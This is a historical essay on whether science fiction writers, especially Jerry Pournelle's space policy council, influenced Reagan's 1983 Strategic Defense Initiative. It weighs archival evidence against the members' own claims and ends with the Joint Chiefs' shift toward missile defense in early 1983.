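# Science fiction writers and defense technology policy: the record since 1906 and what it suggests for AI risk policy

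## How a story could change a defense decision, and how one would know

Speculative fiction covers stories set in an imagined future or a changed world, including science fiction, future-war novels and technological thrillers. Its writers have several times received credit for changing what governments did about weapons, spies and computers. The best-known claim concerns President Ronald Reagan's televised speech of March 23, 1983, which announced that the United States would look for a defense against nuclear missiles. The research program that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents and the press called "Star Wars." The novelist Robert Heinlein later said that the speech came directly out of a report by the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy (the Council), a group of writers, engineers and astronauts to which he belonged. The historian Peter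 Westwick found "no contemporary evidence" that the Council had a direct role in the policy. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* includes both accounts. Judging between them requires knowing what Reagan wanted to change and what would count as evidence.

### Deterrence, the treaty and the speech

Reagan defined deterrence that evening as making sure that anyone who thinks about attacking "concludes that the risks to him outweigh any potential gains" (Los Angeles Times, *Address on Defense and National Security*). With nuclear weapons, the risk is retaliation. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted the United States to have a "clear and unmistakable ability to destroy the attacker as a viable society" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*). Once the Soviet Union had the same ability, the result was mutual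 assured destruction, in which each country could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither stood to gain by attacking.

Under that condition, a missile defense can make war more likely. Suppose two powers have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's on the ground. The remaining 100 could still wreck the attacker, so the attack makes no sense. Now give the attacker a defense that stops nine warheads in ten. It would let 100 through if the other side fired all 1,000, which is still enough to wreck the attacker, but only ten if the other side had 100 left, and a leader in a crisis might think that bearable. An imperfect defense is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, conceded that defenses alongside offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering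 an aggressive policy."

McNamara's second objection, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), was that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to cancel it. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon."

The two governments wrote this reasoning into law. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Article I forbade either side to defend its whole territory. Article III allowed each side two local sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not grow into a regional shield. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around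 Moscow. The United States chose a missile base in North Dakota, switched on its defense there in October 1975, and shut it down within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

Article V, which matters most for what came later, barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Research stayed legal, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the two sides understood the ban to begin when a component left the laboratory for field tests. The treaty held until the United States withdrew in 2002.

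Even without a treaty, stopping a missile is very hard. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes a flight from North Korea to the United States. The rocket burns for the first three to five minutes, and its bright exhaust makes it easy to detect, but an interceptor must already be nearby, in the air near the launch site or in orbit, to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes among discarded rocket parts and any decoys the attacker has packed. A light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path in a vacuum, so the defender must work out which object to hit. After the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute remains, and interceptors can protect only the area right around them. One warhead over a large city could kill a million people, so a defense must be nearly perfect to give decisive protection.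 The United States has worked on the problem for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion, but the report concludes that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic threat from intercontinental missiles.

Reagan knew most of this. He spent the bulk of his speech on his military budget, which opponents in the House of Representatives wanted to cut by $163 billion over five years, and on aerial photographs of Soviet equipment and construction in Cuba, Nicaragua and Grenada. *The Star Wars Speech* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) reports that 80 percent of the text dealt with subjects other than missile defense. Late in the speech, he asked whether it would not be "better to save lives than to avenge them," and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete."

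Reagan's order was modest. He told officials to define a long-term research program, within the limits of the ABM Treaty, toward a goal that he said the country might not reach before the end of the century. In the meantime he would keep the nuclear deterrent. He named no weapon in this passage and did not mention lasers or space, although The Space Review, like many others, describes the plan as one for space-based weapons. Dodge (2023), a supporter, describes a paradigm shift away from mutual assured destruction in *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech*. That is a fair description of the speech's aim, but it somewhat overstates what Reagan ordered.

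### How fiction might reach a decision

Writers can advise officials in person. In 1985 Wright-Patterson Air Force Base hosted Futurist II, a conference on future war attended by eight or so science fiction writers along with Air Force researchers, pilots and professional futurists. Gray (1994), in *There Will Be War!*, pieced the guest list together from published records and letters. This route is the easiest to document, since meetings leave lists and invoices (Futurist II had a budget of $44,105). But fiction itself may matter least here, because a novelist may be useful for an engineering degree or contacts, and the novels may have done no more than earn the invitation.

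A decision-maker can also read a novel or watch a film. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, reviewed Tom Clancy's thriller *Patriot Games* for the *Wall Street Journal*. Dan Quayle, while running for vice president in 1988, cited Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* to back his support for missiles that fighter jets could fire at satellites. Some scholars trace SDI itself to *Murder in the Air*, a film in which Reagan acted. Its plot includes a secret weapon that makes the United States invincible. But Stimmer points out in *Star Wars or Strategic Defense Initiative* that the same scholars discuss other possible causes: Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, the popular movement for a nuclear freeze, and the physicist Edward Teller.

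A story could change a defense decision through a reader who doesn't hold office. The physicist Leo Szilard had read H.G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel that depicts a nuclear war, by 1932. Gray quotes his recollection that Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real" to him when he heard in 1938 that physicists had split the uranium atom.

Fiction can influence the public and, through the public, politicians. George Chesney, a British Army officer, wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), a story about an imaginary war, to argue against military complacency. *The Wrath of Khong* (Slaughter 2024) recounts how German and French authors then used imaginary wars to promote their own policies.

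Lastly, a government can commission stories to explore future threats. Some practitioners call this "FICINT" or "useful fiction." Gray groups it with war games and planning scenarios, which the US military has used for over a century. Because the official interest comes before the story, a later policy that resembles the fiction may only reflect what the government already had in mind.

A story can affect several different things, and people who argue about influence often have different ones in mind. It can affect the agenda by leading officials to ask a question they had not been asking, whatever they then decide. It can affect the content of a policy, such as which weapons, how much money and which legal limits it involves. It can affect how much voters and legislators support the policy. It can also supply the policy's name, though a name may come from people who dislike the policy, as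 "Star Wars" did. Reagan's speech put missile defense on the agenda but specified almost none of the policy's content. Anyone who claims to have shaped the content of SDI therefore needs evidence from the program's later documents.

Political scientists have terms for the looser kinds of influence. Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon (2006), whom Stimmer quotes, describe an informing effect, in which popular culture "provides diffuse knowledge that people bring to bear on political issues." They also describe an enabling effect, in which a reference to popular fiction makes a policy easier to explain or support. Charli Carpenter (2016), who studied the campaign against "killer robots," described a disabling effect, in which such a reference makes a subject look fanciful and makes it easier to ridicule.

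### Five tests for a claim of influence

A claim that a particular work changed a particular decision should meet five conditions.

1. The work reached the decision-maker.
2. It came before the decision.
3. It contained something that was not available from other sources.
4. A document of the time records the link.
5. Without the work, the decision would probably have gone differently.

Checking them is a form of process tracing, in which a researcher follows dated documents and meetings from the supposed cause to the decision and looks for any gap in the evidence.

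Some conditions matter more than others. The claim fails if the work never reached the decision-maker, even secondhand through an aide, or if it appeared too late. Timing is hard to judge because governments announce decisions some time after making them. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day of the speech mentions about 72 hours of work on the text, right up to the deadline. Yet he told his audience that his advisers had "in recent months" been urging an alternative to pure retaliation. A book published in February 1983 would predate the speech but could still have appeared too late to influence the decision.

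Many claims of influence are weak because the same idea or wording was available elsewhere. In a 1978 book on space settlement, J. Peter Vajk wrote that lasers in space "would render ICBMs [intercontinental ballistic missiles] totally obsolete." In 1981 *Omni* magazine ran an article by the novelist Gregory Benford with a subtitle about particle beams threatening to make the MX, a planned American missile, obsolete. Reagan's "impotent and obsolete" can sound like an echo of either. The Space Review concludes only that they all borrowed from a common lexicon, and even that may be too much to infer from one word, since earlier the same evening Reagan had called America's own aging missiles "increasingly obsolete." A match like this is almost as likely if nobody copied anyone as if somebody did, so it is very weak evidence of copying. An odd technical detail, or better still a mistake, that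 appeared first in a novel and then in an official memo would be much stronger evidence.

The lack of a document weakens a claim of influence but does not disprove it, since officials do not write down everything they read. Recollections are a poor substitute for documents, especially once a program has become famous and people have a reason to claim a part in its origin.

Whether the decision would have gone differently without the story is a matter of judgment that archives cannot settle. Gray believes that some science fiction plays a significant role in developing weapons, but he also calls contemporary war "over-determined," meaning that it has more causes than it needs. Where that is true, the outcome would have been the same without any single cause, including a novel.

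The five tests suit a claim about one work and one decision. They are much less useful for an informing effect, because no memo records how a whole generation absorbed a vocabulary. In her study of early military space policy, Slaughter, a US Air Force officer, used a different check, taken from Yuen Foong Khong's work on historical analogies. The check is whether an analogy helps policymakers define their situation, assess the stakes, find a course of action, predict its chances, judge its morality and see the dangers of the alternatives. She argues that the science fiction of the pulp magazines helped with four of these, at least in some cases, but not with the stakes or the chances of success. Her questions help identify how a story could shape an official's thinking, but they cannot establish that it did so for a given official. Slaughter says she had to infer much of the policy from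 programs, budgets and rhetoric because so little of it was written down.

An invented case illustrates the five tests. In March a novelist publishes a thriller in which saboteurs cut a small country's undersea cables, and repairs take months because the only repair ship belongs to a foreign company. In November the country's defense minister orders naval patrols over the cables and the purchase of a repair ship. Five years later the novelist tells an interviewer that the book led to both decisions.

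The minister did read the novel, which came out eight months before the order. He mentioned it to a newspaper in August as his holiday reading. But the navy's request for the patrols is dated January, so the novel can't be credited with them. The evidence is stronger for the repair ship. Before March, nobody in the navy or in parliament had asked who owned it. According to the minutes of a September meeting, the minister asked that question and mentioned the novel. Without the novel, the navy's officers would probably have noticed the gap themselves, since a review of cable repair was due the following spring. The novelist can fairly claim to have put the repair ship on the agenda about half a year early.

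## What the novelists on Reagan's space council said they achieved

The Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy grew out of Reagan's election in November 1980. Space enthusiasts then wrote policy papers for his transition team, and leaders of the American Astronautical Society, a professional body, and the L5 Society decided to present a full plan to the new administration. Since 1975, the L5 Society had promoted the kind of large orbiting settlement that the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed. McCray's *The Right(wing) Stuff* puts the society's membership at no more than about 10,000, with a strong presence in regions full of aerospace and defense firms. The society began with some of the counterculture's spirit but drifted to the right from the late 1970s, and its members argued about putting weapons in space.

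Jerry Pournelle, a novelist and by 1980 one of the L5 Society's most vocal leaders, had contributed to Reagan's speeches when Reagan was governor of California. According to *Organizing for Politics* (Michaud 1986), Pournelle was only the local organizer of the Council's first meeting, but neither of the expected chairmen could attend, so he took the chair and kept it. He also decided whom to invite, and the membership changed from one meeting to the next. The L5 Society and the Vaughan Foundation gave grants for the work, and members contributed some of their own money.

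### The weekend in Tarzana

The first meeting ran from January 30 to February 1, 1981, at Larry Niven's house in Tarzana, Los Angeles. Niven was a novelist who often wrote with Pournelle. Reagan had been president for ten days when the meeting began. Gluckman (1981), in *Space, The Crucial Frontier*, an article for the L5 Society's newsletter, counted about thirty participants. The previous month's issue had given the number as 35.

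Few of the Council's members wrote fiction for a living. Michaud names 29 people and lists four as science fiction writers: Pournelle, Niven, Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson. The others included Thomas Paine, who had run NASA; several former astronauts, among them Gordon Cooper and Walter Schirra; the physicist Freeman Dyson; Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California; and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Gluckman's article adds aerospace managers, including Gordon Woodcock, who led Boeing's study of a "space operations center." The Council made such a center one of its main recommendations, but an official who liked the idea could have got it from Boeing.

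It isn't certain that Heinlein attended the meeting. Michaud includes him, and his name is on a membership list that McCray reproduces. But Gluckman, writing within weeks of the meeting, names Niven and Anderson among the "notables" and leaves out Heinlein, who was more famous than either. Gluckman names only about twenty people, so the omission may mean nothing. Heinlein's attendance matters a little because he later made the strongest claim for what the group had done.

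The participants drafted parts of a report in small groups and kept mailing drafts across the country after they got home. Gregory Benford, a novelist and physicist who took part in the Council's work, described its meetings at Niven's house in a 1994 memoir, *Old Legends*. He remembered buffet meals, hot tubs, an open bar and many word processors. He wrote that the men mostly talked about technology and the women about policy, while Pournelle "stirred the pot and turned up the heat." Pournelle also held more formal meetings at his own home.

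### What the 1981 paper asked for

That weekend the Council set out to draft what it called an insurance policy for the space program, a plan for the next budget year that the Reagan administration might accept. It also set out to plan the next twenty years. The resulting paper, *Space: The Crucial Frontier*, went to Reagan and his advisers.

For the long term, the Council wanted Reagan to announce three goals. The first was an "industrial park" in low Earth orbit, partly operating by the fall of 1988. The second was the technology to build very large structures in high orbit, chiefly satellites that would collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth. The third was a Moon base that would begin mining before the end of the century. The Council also wanted incentives for private companies to develop products and processes in space, and one of its committees titled its report "How to Save Civilization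 and Make a Little Money." The Council ranked planetary science below missions that would build up the country's technical abilities.

The insurance policy came with prices, which Gluckman's article sets out:

| Project | Budget year 1982 | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base in low Earth orbit | $5 million | $4 billion | 1988 |
| Flyby of Halley's Comet | $20 million | $600 million | 1986–87 |
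| Solar power from space | $30 million | $200 billion | 1990–2000 |
| Probe to an asteroid or over the Moon's poles | $50 million | $300 million | 1984 |

The first year would have cost $105 million, none of it for missile defense. Nearly all of the long-term cost was for solar power, but the Council asked only for research at first, with a commitment to follow if some version proved economical. Reagan's budget proposals cut about $600 million from NASA and left almost no room for new projects. The Council's first attempt to persuade him failed on the requests it had priced most carefully.

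Other parts of the paper discussed missile defense. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, describes a section on beam weapons in which the Council predicted that a major war before 2000 would probably end in "total and quite bloodless triumph by the nation owning the space laser system." Another passage said more cautiously that beam weapons in space "may develop into reliable missile defenses." The Council wrote this two years before Reagan's speech, early enough to have influenced it. However, the laser prediction is an argument for winning a war, whereas Reagan talked about saving lives and making nuclear weapons useless to everyone.

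The idea wasn't new in 1981 either. Pournelle and the strategist Stefan Possony, who also came to Tarzana, had raised the possibility of laser defenses in space in a 1969 book. The Lockheed engineer Maxwell Hunter had circulated a paper on them in early 1978, and *Newsweek* mentioned it that February. According to *Remembering Reagan and SDI* (Westwick, 2008), Reagan himself had heard about new missile defense concepts from various sources by 1980, before the Council first met.

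### After the speech

The Council met again in August 1983, five months after Reagan's speech, to draft a response. By then its members and friends disagreed about which weapons to build. Hunter wanted chemical lasers in orbit and thought known technology would be enough. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had founded the lobbying group High Frontier in 1981, wanted 432 satellites that would destroy missiles by hitting them. Wood came from Livermore, a major center of research on beam weapons. Pournelle described the meeting's recommendations as a compromise among these technical camps.

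The resulting report, *Space and Assured Survival*, endorsed the president's proposal as "morally correct, technologically feasible, and economically desirable." The Council wanted to replace assured destruction with "assured survival," meaning that the country would try to shoot missiles down instead of relying on the threat of retaliation. The White House was still working out the details when the Council called for the immediate deployment of defenses, but it did not adopt that recommendation. Reagan had ordered only research, and late that November he and his advisers reportedly decided to expand it.

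Benford later explained that the Council's members favored defense because they considered it more principled and "inevitably more stabilizing than relying on hair-trigger offense." "Inevitably" is too strong for a defense that is only partial. Their second argument, which has held up better, was that the Soviet Union might someday cease to be the enemy and defenses would still be useful against smaller hostile states. Benford added that many science fiction stories, some of them decades old, had already dealt with attacks by such states. This is one of the few places in the members' accounts where fiction itself, and not only its writers, contributed to the Council's thinking.

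Pournelle and the novelist Dean Ing reused large parts of the report in a paperback, *Mutual Assured Survival* (1984), published by Jim Baen, another member of the Council. Broad (1985) reported in the *New York Times* that Reagan praised the "verve and vision" with which the book took up threats to peace and to the country's security. Few novelists have had such an endorsement from a president, but Reagan was praising a book that defended his own program, a year or so after he had announced it. His praise shows that the White House found Pournelle and Ing useful as allies, not that they had given him the idea.

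### Did the 1981 paper reach Reagan?

Pournelle said that someone hand-delivered the first report to the office of William Clark, one of Reagan's advisers, "within hours." The L5 Society claimed that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, had read the report and that a copy had been put on the president's desk. Michaud had collected both claims by 1986. They are compatible, since the Council sent out several copies, but both come from people who wanted the report to have been read.

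Pournelle also had a letter from Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, acknowledging receipt of the Council's work. Reagan and his science adviser, George Keyworth, had both sent compliments. In one letter Keyworth regretted that he could not attend a meeting and said he had asked Wood to represent him. Because these letters were written at the time, they are better evidence than the members' later recollections. They show that senior officials knew about the Council and thought it worth being polite to. But a White House sends out many compliments, and the letters don't show whether anyone acted on the Council's advice.

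Victor Reis, who handled space issues as Keyworth's assistant director, thought that the reports never reached the president and had little effect on policy. He was closer to the decisions than any novelist, but he might not have known about a report that went through Clark or Allen rather than Keyworth's office. He may also have been reluctant to credit the group. McCray points out that former White House officials would naturally resist the suggestion that a group including science fiction writers had influenced them.

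Pournelle's one checkable claim was that Reagan's State of the Union address of January 1984 used language from a Council report. Michaud compared the texts and found "some similarities." These are weak evidence of borrowing, because the Council and the administration already agreed about so much. Even if a speechwriter did borrow from the Council in 1984, that would not show that the Council influenced Reagan's speech of March 1983.

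Michaud thought the Council had been more effective than the other coalitions of space enthusiasts. One of them took until September 1981 to agree on a much vaguer statement, and another never really got going. The Council moved quickly, concentrated on the White House and had well-connected members. Michaud also noted that its views were already close to the administration's. That helps explain why the administration welcomed it, but also makes its influence harder to prove, because officials who agree with a report may well have reached the same conclusion without it.

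### Heinlein's letter to Barney Oliver

Heinlein made his claim during a quarrel about missile defense. *This is grim death* (McCray, 2013) recounts it from the letters in Heinlein's archive. In February 1985 Bernard Oliver, the founding director of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, wrote to Heinlein and politely explained that most scientists saw enormous difficulties in stopping a massive attack, and that decoys would always be cheaper than the means to defeat them. He said engineers had studied the problem since the early Nike missiles, and he was not aware of anything that had changed the balance.

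Heinlein was furious and told Oliver not to mistake him for an uninformed layman. In 1940 he had published "Blowups Happen," which he called the first story about the explosive potential of uranium, and he said that since 1945 the next world war had been his "principal study." He admitted that the missile defense plan had "glaring faults" but said he knew of nothing better. He told Oliver to "back off and shut up; the grownups have work to do" unless he could improve on the plan, in which case Hewlett-Packard could practically write its own contract.

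In this reply, Heinlein claimed a share of the credit. He wrote that "endless effort by a mere handful of us" had brought the matter to the president's attention and led to Reagan's speech, and that the speech had not drawn him into the subject.

Heinlein's testimony gains some credibility from when and where he gave it. He wrote less than two years after the speech, when his memory should have been fresh, and in a private letter, so he wasn't looking for publicity. But he was also arguing with an engineer who knew far more about electronics than he did, and a part in the president's decision was a useful credential. His claim is also vague, since he did not say who had told Reagan what, when they had done so, or who belonged to the handful. McCray takes the handful to mean the Council, which fits Heinlein's other statement that the speech came out of a Council report. It could equally include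 Graham's High Frontier group, since Heinlein wrote prefatory material for a new edition of Graham's book around the time of the speech. McCray, who has worked in Heinlein's papers, knows of no document that links Heinlein's advocacy to the speech.

Broad reported in a newspaper article that same month, on February 25, 1985, that powerful people, including Reagan, were paying careful attention to science fiction writers. He described Heinlein and Pournelle as promoters of High Frontier and named Graham's 1982 proposal as the forerunner of SDI. He did not mention the Council. If its members were telling reporters at the time that they had started SDI, Broad did not include the claim, even though his article was about science fiction writers' influence on powerful people.

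### Missile defense as a way to pay for space

Other writers were more interested in why the Council had tried to persuade Reagan than in whether it had succeeded. Frederik Pohl, a novelist who opposed SDI, complained in an interview with Broad that most of the writers who supported it weren't cold warriors at all, and hoped to "trick the military" into paying for work in space. Norman Spinrad, another novelist, similarly wrote in "Too High the Moon," a 1999 essay for *Le Monde diplomatique*, that missile defense was a way to fund the settlement of space. The essay started an online argument about how influential the Council had been, and Pournelle posted a reply on his website.

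Pournelle had already conceded part of the point in 1985. He told Broad that the military's historic role was to build roads to new frontiers and protect the first settlers. He also called the military "the deepest pocket," though he insisted that he had many other reasons for supporting SDI. The admission is more believable than a boast would be, because people seldom volunteer that they want money from someone else's budget. Pournelle hoped to see a hundred of Graham's battle stations in orbit, each with five or six Americans aboard. He argued that crews would give a clearer warning of an attack, and that having 500 or 600 people in space would be a good start on a settlement.

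Michaud borrows the term "military detour" from William Bainbridge, who used it for the German rocket enthusiasts who built weapons to bring spaceflight closer. Michaud writes that by the late 1970s, some American space advocates were so frustrated with the Ford and Carter administrations that they considered a similar detour.

The Council's 1981 paper is better evidence for Spinrad's account than anyone's memory. It was written before members had any reason to disguise or defend their motives about SDI, and it put prices on an orbiting base, solar power and exploration, with weapons as a secondary theme. But the paper doesn't settle what motivated every member. Pournelle had written about laser defenses in 1969, when there was no missile defense program in space to take money from. Graham and Wood came to the subject from defense work. Michaud does not name Spinrad among the people at the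 first meeting, and Pohl was guessing at the private reasons of colleagues he was quarreling with in print. Spinrad and Pohl's explanation probably fits the space enthusiasts in the L5 Society much better than it fits the soldiers and weapons scientists.

The L5 Society was divided too. Isaac Asimov resigned from its board of governors because it would not take a firm stand against missile defense. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke testified against SDI in Congress and argued for joint missions with the Soviet Union to places such as Mars. Because science fiction writers disagreed, an administration that wanted missile defense could listen to Pournelle and ignore Clarke. This makes it harder to tell whether the writers shaped the policy or were only useful in supporting it.

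### How much the members' word is worth

Members of the Council are good witnesses to what they wrote, whom they sent it to and who wrote back, and the surviving papers mostly match their accounts. But they were not in the White House when Reagan made his decision. They had recommended space weapons in 1981, and when the president called for missile defense in 1983, they inferred that their recommendation had led to his speech. The inference was natural, but several other groups had also worked for years before the speech and could have inferred the same about themselves. Hunter and three colleagues from industry had briefed senators on space lasers in 1979, and Graham had published his plan in 1982.

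The later accounts were also written with knowledge of what had happened since the speech. Benford wrote his memoir eleven years after it. He recalled a Council meeting in August 1984 "in a mood of high celebration," at which the members felt that their pioneering work had paid off beyond anything imaginable in 1982. He was well placed to describe the mood, which is evidence of what the members believed. He added that a senior Soviet adviser had told him, years later, that SDI broke the military's hold on Soviet foreign policy. That claim is secondhand, and it concerns the program's effects once it existed.

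Niven spoke of bankrupting the Soviet Union. Even if SDI did that, it would not show who persuaded Reagan to start the program. The idea that SDI could bankrupt the Soviets was around before the Soviet Union fell, and not only among supporters. Asimov told Broad in 1985 that SDI was "just a device to make the Russians go broke," and predicted that the Americans would go broke as well. After 1991, helping to start SDI could sound like helping to win the Cold War, so council members had more reason to remember their own role as a large one.

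They had practical reasons as well. Pournelle and Ing had a book to sell, and the L5 Society depended on members who wanted to hear that their dues had bought influence. These motives don't show that anyone lied, and Heinlein seems to have believed every word he wrote to Oliver. But their confidence adds little to the evidence, since they would have felt much the same even if Reagan had never opened the report.

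The most promising lead in Pournelle's files is the letter in which Keyworth asked Wood to stand in for him, because it identifies an official and the person who could have reported back to him. But Wood worked on space weapons at Livermore, so he could have told Keyworth about those weapons without attending a meeting of novelists.

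## What the archives show about the origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative

George Keyworth, the science adviser who asked Lowell Wood to represent him at a Council meeting, would have been a poor way to reach the president. He doubted that missile defense could work, and the men who planned Reagan's announcement did not tell him about it until a few days beforehand. *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom 1989) reconstructs who did know from private letters, meeting notes and interviews with many of the people involved. Donald Baucom was the official historian of the agency that ran SDI. The job gave him unusual access, but the agency had reason to prefer that generals, rather than novelists, be seen as the program's founders. He did most of his interviews in 1987 and 1988, and his witnesses contradict one another about some of the most important days.

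### Earlier defenses and the MX

In 1944 the Allies considered defending London against German V-2 rockets by filling the air in front of them with artillery fire. They would have needed 320,000 shells to make a hit likely, and the duds falling back on the city would have done more harm than the rocket. The US Army kept looking for a better defense until it closed its missile defense site in North Dakota in early 1976. After that it continued only research, with no plans to deploy a system.

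Missile defense research continued to produce results. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, visited the Army's missile defense center in Alabama in November 1978 and found much more powerful computers, experiments with new ways of intercepting warheads, and studies of lasers that might destroy a rocket while its engines were still burning. The historian Peter Westwick thinks other technologies mattered more than lasers. In a passage that The Space Review quotes, he traces SDI chiefly to advances in microelectronics, in radars that steer their beams electronically, and in infrared detectors that can pick out a warm object against cold space.

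Meanwhile, Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their silos. The Air Force wanted a new missile, the MX, and a way to base it so that it would survive a surprise attack. Jimmy Carter planned to shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Utah's state government opposed the plan, as did the leaders of the Mormon church in May 1981, and Reagan canceled it that October. His last proposal, in November 1982, was "dense pack," which would have crowded the missiles together in Wyoming so that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. On December 8 General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, revealed that the chiefs disagreed about it, and the House of Representatives withheld the money. By then four administrations had considered more than thirty ways of basing the missile.

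Baucom treats this failure as the main reason missile defense came back. The country could neither hide its missiles nor agree on where to put them, so shooting down the attacking warheads began to look like a reasonable alternative. This failure explains the timing better than the idea of space-based defense does, because people had been proposing lasers in space for years with little effect.

### What Reagan brought with him

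Some explanations of SDI begin with Reagan's imagination. The secret weapon in his film *Murder in the Air* (1940) is an "inertia projector" that can disable enemy aircraft. McCray counts the film among many influences on Reagan's thinking and cites *Way Out There in the Blue*, Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI, for the details.

The film easily passes two of the five tests, since Reagan was in it and it came out 43 years before the speech. It does badly on the other three. The projector stops airplanes, whereas Reagan talked about missiles and named no weapon, so no detail in the speech could have come from the film. The film also can't explain why he acted in 1983 and not in 1981. A looser claim is easier to believe. In *Way Out There In the Blue*, a review of FitzGerald's book of the same title, Lowndes (2001) discusses the public's enthusiasm for laser satellites alongside Tocqueville's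 remark that Americans are "haunted by visions of what will be." Such an informing effect might help explain why voters liked the plan, but millions of people had absorbed the same visions, so it does little to explain why this president proposed it.

The second story begins at the end of July 1979, when Reagan visited the command post of NORAD, the North American air defense command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. He watched simulated warheads cross a screen toward American targets. He and his aide Martin Anderson asked General James Hill whether anything could stop them. Hill said no, and added that the mountain itself would probably not survive. Reagan and Anderson talked about it all the way back to California.

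The story depends heavily on Anderson, who told it to Baucom in 1987 and published it in a memoir a year later. Anderson was not always reliable. Baucom discounts his claim that Reagan raised missile defense with the Joint Chiefs in December 1982, because Anderson had left the White House by then and three people who were still there remembered things differently. But there is a document from the summer of 1979, a campaign memo Anderson wrote in August proposing missile defense. Part of his argument was that a candidate with a reputation as a hawk would do better politically to promise protection than a large increase in offensive weapons.

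Reagan knew about missile defense before the NORAD visit, though the visit may well have moved him. Edward Teller had invited him to the Livermore laboratory in November 1967, when its scientists were preparing nuclear tests for an American interceptor missile. By 1976 Reagan was comparing deterrence to two men pointing cocked guns at each other's heads. In 1979, at about the time of the NORAD visit, he read a draft article by Wallop that called for about 25 laser stations in orbit, and he sent back supportive remarks. Wallop later made the case to him in person at a camp in the Sierra Nevada.

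Wallop's ideas can be traced to a paper on space lasers by Maxwell Hunter, the Lockheed engineer. Hunter had circulated it among friends and colleagues, and it got him invited to a symposium in Washington in the summer of 1978. At dinner afterward he met Angelo Codevilla, who worked for Wallop. Codevilla took a copy and later introduced the two men, and Wallop brought the paper's main idea to the future president. The Council's admirers would need to document a similar sequence of contacts, and this one was complete more than a year before the Council first met.

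### Two years of lobbying by High Frontier

Daniel Graham, the retired general, had even better access. He briefed Reagan in a New Hampshire motel on February 22, 1980, while Reagan was preparing for a primary debate, and Reagan took notes. Graham saw Reagan again at the White House on February 17, 1981, sixteen days after the Council's weekend in Tarzana and before the Council issued its paper.

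That spring Graham began working with Karl Bendetsen, a former under secretary of the Army. Graham would direct a technical study, and Bendetsen would recruit a panel of people whom Reagan knew and trusted. They included Joseph Coors, the brewer; Jaquelin Hume, a California food manufacturer; William Wilson, Reagan's envoy to the Vatican; and Teller. A St. Louis lawyer gave $100,000, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, housed the project. The project's name, High Frontier, repeated Gerard O'Neill's phrase for his peaceful space settlements. Graham later claimed that this was an accident.

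On January 8, 1982, Bendetsen, Coors and Hume spent about twenty minutes with Reagan in the Oval Office and handed him a short memo. They wanted a doctrine of "assured survival," a special organization like the one that built the atomic bomb, and a task force to choose defensive weapons. Twelve days later Reagan wrote to Bendetsen and promised to move quickly to the next phase.

Very little happened. Keyworth and another aide had already told a staff meeting that the proposals involved very difficult technical problems. Keyworth then set up a panel of scientists, which took some interest in lasers but concluded that technology was unlikely to offer the president any major new strategic options. In December 1982 Bendetsen's group drafted a passage on missile defense for Reagan's next State of the Union address, but other White House staff kept it out.

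Graham had lost patience long before and published his study in March 1982 over the panel's furious objections. He estimated that his network of interceptor satellites would cost $12.6 billion. Defense Department analysts thought the cost would be closer to $300 billion and called the technology "one viewgraph deep," meaning that it existed mainly on slides. Graham also promised solar power satellites and 3.8 million jobs from industry in space, which sounds much like the Council's 1981 paper. Teller had already complained to Bendetsen that Graham was too optimistic about solar power, and the idea doesn't appear in Reagan's speech.

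High Frontier kept missile defense under discussion in Washington and helped persuade Reagan that his friends would support him. But for more than a year the panel got almost nothing it asked for, even though it had money, a famous physicist and a private meeting with the president. This makes it hard to believe that a report from Tarzana, with none of those advantages, had persuaded Reagan to pursue missile defense in 1981.

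### The chiefs change their advice

In the fall of 1982, the MX plans collapsed, and the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, was succeeding. In November, freeze proposals passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The Catholic bishops were also drafting a letter on the morality of nuclear arms.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser, wanted to "outflank the freeze movement." He also wanted something the Soviets would value enough to bargain for, in a field where the United States had the technical lead. That fall, he told Reagan he was working on an idea. A colleague, Admiral John Poindexter, had been thinking about a similar approach and put some of the National Security Council's staff to work on missile defense.

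Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, came to support missile defense for different reasons. He believed the search for an MX base was leading the country into a "strategic valley of death." As a devout Catholic, he also worried about the bishops' letter, because the Navy's chief chaplain had told him that sailors were leaving the service over it. But he had nothing to propose until he had lunch with Teller on January 20, 1983.

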